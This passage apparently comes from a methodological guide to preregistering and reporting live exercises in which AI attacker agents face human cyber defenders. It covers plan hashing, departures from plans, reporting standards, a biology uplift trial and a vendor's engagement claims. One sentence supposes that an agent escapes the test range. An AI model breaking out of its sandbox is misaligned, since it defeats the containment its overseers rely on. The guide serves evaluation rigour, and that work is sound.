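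| Secondary outcomes | Furthest stage reached, time to breach and service downtime, as descriptions without significance tests. |
| Departures | The organisers log each one within a day and report the planned result beside any changed one. |
| Release | Plan, logs and code become public 30 days after the last match, apart from the network map. |
| Declaration | The signatories confirm that no match has begun. |

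Some of these commitments are debatable. For example, the safety stop counts against the attacker, even though an agent that escapes the range may be more capable than one that stays inside. The organisers should report any escape prominently, regardless of its effect on the breach rate.

### When the range has to stay secret

Publishing the full plan early would spoil this exercise, because the defenders would learn that the attacker wants the payroll record. An organiser who wants to reuse the network may also need to hide its flaws for years. But the organiser can usually still publish the number of matches, the decision rule and the rules for handling crashes from the start, and withhold only the target and the network details.

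There are three common ways to register the secret part:

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoed registration | A registry received this text on this date | Whether the organisers registered other versions, and whether they will ever release this one if the choice is theirs |
| Published hash | The plan released later is identical to the one behind the hash | Whether other hashes exist, whether the plan is any good, and when it existed unless someone else dated the hash |
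| Deposit with a third party | An outsider received the plan on this date and can compare it with the report | Whether the outsider is independent and careful |

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, recommend private registration to researchers who fear that rivals will steal their ideas. The researchers can publish the record whenever they choose. For a cyber exercise, a registry that publishes automatically when the embargo ends is better, because the organisers then can't bury a plan that produced an unwelcome result.

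A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the plan gives a completely different fingerprint. The organisers publish the hash before the first match and the plan after the last one. Anyone can then compute the hash of the released plan and check that it is the same as the published hash. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second plan with the same hash.

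If the plan follows a known template with only a few blanks, an outsider could guess it by hashing every likely version, so the organisers should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. They should also keep an unaltered copy of the hashed file, because opening it in a word processor and saving it again can change the hash.

A dishonest organiser could publish ten hashes for ten plans, each with a different primary outcome, and later reveal only the plan that fits the results. In 1966, Bakan mentioned a colleague's suggestion that researchers post themselves a letter describing the planned test, so that the postmark would prove the date. This has the same weakness, because a researcher could post several letters. Organisers can deal with this problem by listing all their hashes in one public place and promising to reveal every plan by a fixed date.

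A third party, such as a university or a government institute, can read the secret plan and confirm that it is specific enough to be useful, which nobody can tell from a hash. It is probably best to use both, so that the public doesn't depend entirely on the third party's word.

None of these methods proves that the organisers wrote the plan before seeing any results. Live exercises have an advantage here over most AI experiments because participants can confirm when the matches took place. With twelve teams of five, sixty people can do so. But the organisers could also have done private runs on a copy of the range, which participants would not have seen, so a third party should also be able to inspect the range's access logs.

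### Which departures matter

Few researchers follow their plans exactly. Willroth and Atherton (2024) cite Claesen and colleagues, who examined 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. Twenty-five departed from the plan in at least one way, and nine of those disclosed none of their departures. Explanations from the researchers who ran the studies included reviewers' suggestions, honest mistakes and details they had considered too minor to mention.

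A departure from the plan is harmless if it cannot affect the result, as when organisers move a match to another room or replace a sick judge with an equally trained one. It is usually also harmless if the organisers made it before they could know which side it would help. A departure is most dangerous when the people making it already know the score and it would alter the conclusion.

*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) lists five situations in which researchers may need to depart from their plan. The examples and responses here apply those situations to a cyber exercise. An auxiliary hypothesis is a background assumption that the test relies on, for example that the outcome measures what it should.

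| Situation | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | A fire alarm ends a match after five hours | Replay against a reserve team, whoever was ahead |
| Error in the plan | The time limit is eight hours on one page and six on another | Use the limit in the teams' briefing, and report both results |
| Missing information | The attacker sends the code with one character missing | Let judges who don't know the total decide, and report both counts |
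| Untested assumption fails | Two blue teams share a member, so their matches are not independent | Report the planned interval, then repeat the analysis without each team in turn |
| Auxiliary hypothesis fails | The code was also in a public backup, so having it does not prove a breach | Use the payroll server's logs, and label the result as a changed outcome |

Lakens judges departures from the plan by their effects on the severity of the test and the validity of the inference. A test is severe if it is likely to support a true claim and contradict a false one. An inference is valid if it is approximately true. A departure can raise severity, validity or both, or raise one while lowering the other.

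Suppose the attacker breaches nine blue teams. In a tenth match it opens the payroll record two minutes before time runs out, but can't send the code because the organisers' submission page is down. Under the plan, the result is 9 of 12, which is inconclusive. Counting the tenth match makes it 10 of 12, which supports the claim. Counting it is arguably more valid, because the attacker did what the exercise was trying to detect. But it makes the test less severe, because the organisers would be changing the rule knowing that one more breach would make the result positive. They should report both totals and state that the claim holds only under the changed rule.

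Reporting the planned analysis beside the changed one shows readers how the departure affected the results. The departure hardly matters if the two agree, but if they disagree, the conclusion depends on a decision made after the event. Willroth and Atherton recommend reporting both whenever possible and provide a table for disclosing each departure. It records the type of change, the reason, the timing, the plan's original wording, what the researchers did instead, and how the change might affect a reader's interpretation. A separate part covers unregistered steps, which are decisions the plan did not settle. The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* is an online form for the same purpose.

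It is hard to prove afterwards that a change to the plan was made before the analysis. *Multi-Stage Registration*, a May 2025 post from the Meta-Research Center, describes an imaginary researcher who added participants and removed some data before analysing anything. He discloses this honestly, but readers have only his word for the timing. The proposed solution is to register in stages. The organisers of an exercise could file a second registration after the last match, listing every incident and how they intend to treat it, before the analyst receives the results.

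Researchers lose little by disclosing and explaining departures from their plan. Willroth and Atherton asked journal editors how a departure would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The average was 3.3 if the researchers disclosed and explained the departure, and 1.3 if reviewers discovered it. The final sample included only 34 of the 170 editors contacted, and these may be the ones who care most about preregistration, but the gap is large.

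### Does registration work?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

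Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some measure of heart health other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), which is close to the old rate. This suggests that naming the outcome in advance prevented many doubtful claims.

However, every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so anything else that changed around that time could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin argue against one rival explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). A shortage of effective new drugs is harder to rule out. Also, 18 of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before the registry ClinicalTrials.gov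 opened in 2000, so many of them had probably begun enrolling patients before registration could fix their outcomes.

Economists can register a study without registering a detailed analysis plan, so the effects of the two can be compared. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. One of their methods was to look for an unusually large number of results just on the significant side of a threshold. Registration alone made no detectable difference, but registered trials with an analysis plan showed less sign of p-hacking, at least around p = 0.05.

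Only 44 of the articles had an analysis plan, and researchers who write one may be more careful in other ways. Brodeur and colleagues also warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. They call their study exploratory because they can't prove that they posted their plan before starting the analysis. Even so, their finding makes sense, because a registration that names only a topic and an end date leaves the researcher free to choose almost everything that affects the result.

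Evidence from psychology is mixed on whether preregistered studies report fewer significant results. Toth and colleagues found in 2021 that 48% of hypotheses in preregistered studies had significant results, compared with 66% in other studies. In 2024, van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found no such difference, although the preregistered studies typically had larger samples. Vaccaro wrongly cites this comparison as evidence that preregistered studies report more null results. The two findings may differ because Toth and colleagues counted only hypotheses that researchers had stated explicitly, while van den Akker and colleagues included many that never appeared in a paper's introduction or discussion. Researchers have less reason to want a particular result for those hypotheses.

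A paper described as preregistered may not have preregistered its main analysis. In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper by Protzko and colleagues, which had reported that new psychological findings replicated at a high rate when laboratories used rigorous methods, including preregistration. Critics had shown that the researchers had not preregistered the analysis behind this claim, although the paper said they had. The researchers accepted the retraction on that ground but disputed other criticisms. Individual experiments in the project did have registered plans, so a reader who checks a registration needs to confirm that it includes the headline analysis.

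All this evidence is observational, and none of it comes from cyber exercises. It supports writing a detailed plan that readers can easily compare with the report, but it gives little reason to trust a study merely because it has a registration number.

### Review before the first match

A registered report adds journal review to a registered plan. Researchers submit the exercise's question, methods and planned analysis to a journal before collecting data, so they can still make changes that reviewers ask for. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the results, even if they are dull, as long as the researchers follow the plan and disclose any departures.

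In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Part of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports when they expect a null result. But a 96% success rate is hard to explain without selective reporting or publication.

One advantage of registered reports for live exercises is that reviewers can find flaws before the matches, when the organisers can still correct them. If a reviewer finds a flaw afterwards, the organisers may have to wait a year to correct it. But if review takes four months, a model frozen before review may be out of date by the first match. The organisers could instead submit a rule for choosing the model, such as the newest version that a named developer offers to the public on 1 March, and a limit on how long the team may spend adapting its prompts.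 They would then freeze and register the agent itself after the reviewers have approved everything else.

### Objections and replies

Horton, Filippas and Manning argued in 2023 that preregistration makes sense for expensive experiments, but they saw little benefit when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who doubts the result can run the experiment again. Vaccaro replies that low cost also makes it easier to try many versions and report only one. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because it shows only the version that was reported. She adds that reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing, yet registries for such reviews have wide support. In live exercises, the objection to preregistration applies only to the practice runs, because the matches are hard to repeat.

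Researchers can also explore widely, write a plan around whatever worked, and register it as if they were just starting. A pilot history and a signed declaration make this riskier, as Vaccaro argues, but they don't prevent lying. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that a fraudulent researcher could create several registrations or register a finished study. Registration mainly helps honest researchers, who may otherwise forget what they predicted or fail to notice how the results shaped their choices.

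A more understandable worry is that plans stifle discovery. Gelman and Loken wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data. The 2026 western regional final supports their point, because nobody would have thought to register a hypothesis about how AI defenders respond to a false message from the red team. Yet defenders may have learned more from that episode than from the final ranking. Organisers who register a plan can still report such a finding if they label it exploratory, and can then test it on a practice range without waiting for next year's event. The Center for Open Science also reassures researchers in its guidance that a plan is not binding.

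Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020, correctly, that preregistration doesn't by itself improve theories or scientific reasoning. If the payroll code sits in an unprotected folder, registering the exercise won't make it a better measure of the security of a real company's network. Lakens also accepts that registration doesn't in itself make a study better or worse, and suggests that researchers who are making arbitrary choices may not be ready to test a hypothesis. An organiser in that position should run a descriptive exercise and publish it as one.

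Rubin (2025) makes the more technical objection that nobody knows the false-positive rate of a registered procedure if it allows departures that depend on the data. Readers then can't judge the severity of the test any better than if the researchers had registered nothing. The debate continues, and *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) sides with Lakens. Rubin is right about a result that rests only on the changed analysis. But if the organisers also report the planned analysis, the planned analysis still has the false-positive rate they calculated before the first match.

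## Reporting the result and judging someone else's

After the last match, the organisers have to show readers what happened and how it differed from the plan. There seems to be no reporting standard for live AI cyber exercises, but organisers can borrow most of the reporting items they need from medicine and from tests of AI models. Readers can use the same items to judge published claims.

### What existing standards require

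Many medical journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for what AI developers should publish about tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and they expect that extending these to cybersecurity would be fairly simple. In the table below, the items on the AI system, the human comparison and the conclusion come from STREAM, and the rest from CONSORT.

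| Item | What the standard requires | In a live exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Registry, number and date, and where to find the protocol and analysis plan | The registered plan, or its hash and release date |
| Departures | Important changes after the start, with reasons | The log of departures, with the planned result beside any changed one |
| Flow | Numbers assigned, treated as intended and analysed, with reasons for every loss | Every scheduled match |
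| Main result | The result for each group, and the size of the effect with its precision | Breaches, matches and the interval, ahead of any other finding |
| Other analyses | Which ones the researchers specified beforehand | The word "exploratory" beside every finding that the data suggested |
| Delivery | The treatment as participants actually received it | Restarts, hints and any other human intervention |
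| AI system | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompting, tools, and limits on time and tokens | The frozen agent configuration and its budget |
| Human comparison | Number, qualifications and recruitment of the people, and their time, tools and incentives | The same facts about the blue teams and any human attackers |
| Conclusion | What evidence would have overturned it, and whether the developer registered this beforehand | The decision rule |
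| Interests | Funding, the funders' role, and the authors' financial and other conflicts | Who built the agent, who paid for the exercise, and who decided to publish |

For yes-or-no outcomes, CONSORT requires both the difference and the ratio, because either alone can mislead. If one attacker breaches one of twelve blue teams and another breaches three of twelve, the second attacker's breach rate is three times as high, but the difference is only two teams.

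Under STREAM, a developer gets credit only for information in the report itself. This is a good rule for exercises too, since readers shouldn't have to piece a result together from a press release, a product page and an appendix.

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, opens its report on GPT-5.5 with a good example of how to describe an AI system. It says that it tested two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April 2026 with the biological content filter switched off, so readers can see at once that the results may not apply to the product on sale. A report also needs to include how the configuration changed over time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators who refine their methods as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its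 effect on the results.

McCaslin and colleagues take much of their advice about human comparisons from Wei and colleagues (2025). Ideally, researchers choose the number of participants with a power calculation, which estimates how likely a sample of a given size is to detect a real difference. They also give participants enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard, and disclose any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. In the ARTEMIS study, for example, the professionals and the agents had different instructions, and the report should state this beside the ranking.

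Government guidance from 2026 mostly covers simpler tests. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, announced a draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts is about analysing and reporting results, but the draft covers only automated benchmarks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance and misstate uncertainty. The international network's guidance, from July, excludes tests of AI agents, studies of how much AI helps people, and the interpretation of results. According to AISI, whose country belongs to the network, members were still raising open questions about evaluating agents when they met in Seoul this year. *Evaluation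 Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that is closer to what exercises need in one respect, because it includes the plan and readiness checks that outsiders can verify before the test begins.

There is some evidence that checklists help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials that found more complete reporting of 25 of 27 items in journals that endorsed CONSORT. They acknowledge that this can't prove the checklist caused the difference. Both standards cover only reporting, so a badly designed exercise can satisfy every item.

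### Accounting for every match

CONSORT's flow diagram shows how many people entered a trial, how many dropped out and how many the researchers analysed. A table does the same job for a small exercise. This one is for an imaginary result of the exercise with twelve blue teams:

| Stage | Number | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Employers invited | 31 | 17 declined or did not reply |
| Teams recruited | 14 | 12 to play and 2 in reserve |
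| Matches scheduled | 12 | |
| Ran without incident | 10 | 7 breaches |
| Stopped by a range outage | 1 | Replayed against a reserve team, which the AI breached |
| Stopped by an agent crash | 1 | Both restarts failed, so "no breach" |
| Excluded | 0 | |
| Counted in the main result | 12 | 8 breaches |

The numbers have to add up, so a missing match would be obvious. Readers can also work out the result under other rules. For example, excluding the crash would make it 8 of 11.

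A second table should then give the result of each match. Four lines of it might look like this:

| Match | Counted result | Time to breach | Furthest stage | Restarts | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breach | 2 h 10 min | Sent the code | 0 | None |
| 2 | No breach | Over 8 h | Control of the payroll server | 1 | None |
| 3, first attempt | Not counted | Stopped at 5 h | Inside the network | 0 | Range outage |
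| 3, replay | Breach | 6 h 40 min | Sent the code | 0 | Reserve team |

The organisers should include the abandoned attempt at match 3, even though it doesn't count, because it shows whether they replayed a match the AI was losing. A reader who disagrees with the definition of a breach can instead count control of the server in match 2, just as Balassone and colleagues' list of matches let readers apply other definitions of defence.

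### What to withhold and who can vouch for it

Some details of a cyber exercise are dangerous to publish, such as unpatched vulnerabilities, working attack code, or prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Publishing a map of the network could also make it less useful for future exercises. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report.

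Secrecy is much harder to justify for the number of matches, the results, the exclusions, the number of configurations tried or the source of funding, because none of these would help an attacker. An organiser with a secret range can usually publish the whole flow table with letters in place of machine names.

A sentence such as "independent experts reviewed our findings" is of little use, because readers can't tell what the experts saw. A useful statement would be closer to this:

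The auditor received the complete logs of all twelve matches on 4 May, recounted the breaches without seeing the organisers' count, and reached the same result in every match. The auditor also read the secret part of the plan, confirmed that its hash matched the published one, and found it specific enough to decide each match. The auditor found no earlier runs on the range in the access logs. The organisers paid the auditor a fixed fee and could not change this statement.

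In a small exercise, the auditor should check every match. If the organisers misreported one of twelve matches and the auditor checked four at random, the auditor would miss the mistake two-thirds of the time.

The auditor also needs to be free to publish unfavourable results. SecureBio says it has released reports on its pre-release assessments independently of the model developers, and plans to continue when necessary. An organiser can write the same freedom into the contract before the first match, when nobody knows the results.

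### A null result beside a suggestive one

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a main result that showed no benefit from language models and several others that suggested one. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks.

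Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, 13 with language models and 12 without. The main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks. The p-values in the next table are one-sided, so they test only for a benefit.

| Result | Status | With language models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks completed | Primary | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
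| Cell culture | Secondary | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | Supporting | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |
| Core tasks, pooled model | Post hoc | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | |
| A typical task, pooled model | Post hoc | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | |

The headlines "AI does not help novices" and "AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful" would both be misreadings of this table.

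Too few people finished for the primary result to show that language models are useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the language model group, or roughly 14 and 31 people, but only five and four finished. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points higher in the internet group, and Newcombe's method gives a 95% interval from 10 points worse with language models to 7 points better. The result is still informative, because the 22-point gain the trial was designed to detect is well outside that interval.

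The estimate of 1.4 comes from a model the researchers fitted afterwards to combine evidence from all five tasks. The estimate's interval runs from a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. For the core tasks, the observed ratio was below 1, but the model gives a ratio above 1 because it also uses the other results. This is a legitimate way to use scarce data, but with only five tasks, predictions for a sixth depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

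People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four.

The paper's wording reflects all this in most places. The abstract begins with the primary result and labels the pooled estimate as post hoc. The wording is less careful in the discussion, which says that access to language models "did improve" cell culture. In the main analysis, the one-sided p-value for that task was 0.059, and a two-sided test would give about 0.10. The result is clearer among regular attenders, but people joined or left that group after the trial began.

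A fair summary of the trial would be:

Four of 77 novices with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 without. The trial found no evidence of a benefit and makes a gain as large as 22 percentage points unlikely, but too few people finished to rule out a smaller one. An exploratory model suggests about 1.4 times as many successes on a typical task with language models, but the interval includes no benefit, and only a new trial can test the estimate.

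Hong and colleagues report that they registered the trial on the AsPredicted registry (number 235922) before participants started, and that they registered the analysis plan separately (number 249463) after the start but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. The original registration specified a large-sample test. The later plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test because so few people had succeeded. This change was the right choice and made no difference to the conclusion.

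Another change affected the primary outcome. After the laboratory work ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production, one of the three core tasks, to a fifth of the original. They explained that they had given participants too little material to reach the original threshold. They still didn't know which group the change would help, so it probably didn't bias the comparison. Even so, the primary result under the original threshold should appear beside the new one.

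The treatment also changed during the trial, as GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The result therefore applies to the models the three developers offered that summer as a group, and can't be attributed to any one model.

The researchers declared no competing interests and disclosed their funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. They wrote that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation, but two funders each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. That doesn't mean anyone influenced the paper. Because the researchers disclosed the arrangement, readers can take it into account.

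### Eight questions for judging a claim

A reader who comes across a claim about an AI cyber exercise can ask:

1. What exactly is the claim, and which attackers, defenders and networks does it cover?
2. How many separate matches support it?
3. What counted as success, and who decided?
4. Does the report account for every match and every configuration the team tried?
5. What did the organisers fix before they saw any results?
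6. What is the comparison, and did both sides face the same conditions?
7. How far could the true answer be from the reported one, given the number of matches?
8. Who benefits from the claim, and has anyone else checked it?

The order saves time. If nobody can say what the claim covers, there is no point in checking its confidence interval.

### Armadin against TENEX.ai

On 3 August 2026, Armadin (2026) announced the results of a three-day engagement on the network of an unnamed "leading global institution". Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing. Its AI agents attacked, while TENEX.ai, which sells security monitoring by AI agents under human analysts, handled the alerts. The attackers had no privileged credentials or source code, and the institution did not configure its security tools to let them through. Using a real network with working defences made the test more realistic than almost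 any cyber range.

The two companies published plenty of numbers:

| Reported number | What it measures | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million offensive actions by 26,000 agents | How busy the attackers were | How many actions achieved anything |
| 38 validated attack paths | Routes that Armadin considers proven | Who validated them, and how far each one led |
| 238 findings, 98 of them "significant" | Weaknesses that Armadin recorded | The scale of severity, and how many findings overlap |
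| 100% of 101,169 alerts triaged | Every alert got a decision | How many decisions were right, and which attacks set off no alert |
| 2,400 analyst-hours of work | The companies' estimate for doing the investigation by hand | Whether anyone tested the estimate |

The companies don't report how many attacks the defenders detected or stopped, or how long detection took, so readers can't tell which side did better. They also don't explain how the defenders responded to the attack, whether the defenders were allowed to block it, or whether the analysts knew it was coming.

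The defenders' results appear to rely partly on the attackers' records. TENEX.ai reconstructed 38 attack paths and reached a conclusion on 238 findings, exactly the numbers that Armadin reported. The defenders probably worked from Armadin's list, though they could have found everything themselves. The companies also report that attacker activity made up one in every 13,338 of the 231 billion recorded events. That comes to 17.3 million events, almost the same as Armadin's count of its own actions, so somebody may have calculated the ratio by dividing the total number of events by Armadin's count.

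The most useful missing number is the share of the 238 findings that the defences caught at the time. TENEX.ai probably already has it, because for each finding it recorded which existing detections had identified the activity and whether the logs could prove it. The companies could publish that share without naming the institution or describing any weakness.

The role of the human analysts is also unclear. Armadin says they remained accountable for every decision to investigate or escalate. If the alerts arrived around the clock, they came at about 23 a minute, so the analysts can hardly have examined each one. They may have reviewed groups of alerts or only the most serious ones, and whoever reports such a result should say which.

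The agents' starting position matters too, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy range. The attack began at the external perimeter and also covered the internal network, but the companies don't say whether the agents broke in from outside or had a connection inside.

The exercise involved millions of actions, but it is only one trial of how AI attackers fare against defenders like these, with one attacker, one defender and one network. It includes no comparison with a human attacker or a conventional security team. Both companies say they do this kind of work continuously for customers, so readers would also need to know why they chose to publish this engagement. Both sell the product that the result appears to recommend, and the announcement doesn't mention a registered plan or an outside auditor.

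A modest claim about what is possible remains. According to its developer, an AI attacker without privileged credentials found exploitable weaknesses in a real institution that had a working security programme. The institution or an outside auditor could establish this by confirming one attack path. It is also plausible that TENEX.ai's system can process alerts and logs on this scale.

The engagement does not show that AI agents under human analysts can stop an AI attacker, that they do better than a conventional team, or that they save 2,400 hours. It also cannot support the companies' prediction that organisations that test their defences once a year will discover their weaknesses too late. The prediction may be true, but supporting it would require comparing organisations that test at different intervals.

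### Wording the conclusion

The conclusion should give the count, the interval and the result under the decision rule, and then state the claim no more broadly than the estimand allows. These examples are for the exercise with twelve blue teams, where the plan required ten breaches to support the claim:

| Result | Suitable wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: 11 of 12 | "The AI attacker breached 11 of 12 blue teams (92%; 95% interval 62% to just under 100%). This meets the threshold registered before the first match, and supports the claim that this configuration breaches more than half of such teams on this network." | "AI defeats 92% of security teams" |
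| Weak: 10 of 12, one disputed | "The AI attacker breached 10 of 12 blue teams (83%; 95% interval 52% to 98%), which just meets the registered threshold. Two judges disagreed about one breach and a third decided it. Without that breach, the result would have been inconclusive." | "The AI clearly outperformed human defenders" |
| Inconclusive: 8 of 12 | "The AI attacker breached 8 of 12 blue teams (67%; 95% interval 35% to 90%). The exercise did not establish whether it would breach more than half of such teams." | "AI beats two teams in three", or "AI has no advantage over defenders" |

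The inconclusive result is the easiest to misreport, because both phrases to avoid sound like ordinary summaries of it. The organisers can still add that all eight breaches were real and that any of the eight teams would want to know how the attacker got in.

The press release should use the same sentence as the report. If that sentence is too long for a headline, "AI attacker breaches 8 of 12 teams in test too small to settle the question" is accurate and fits on one line.
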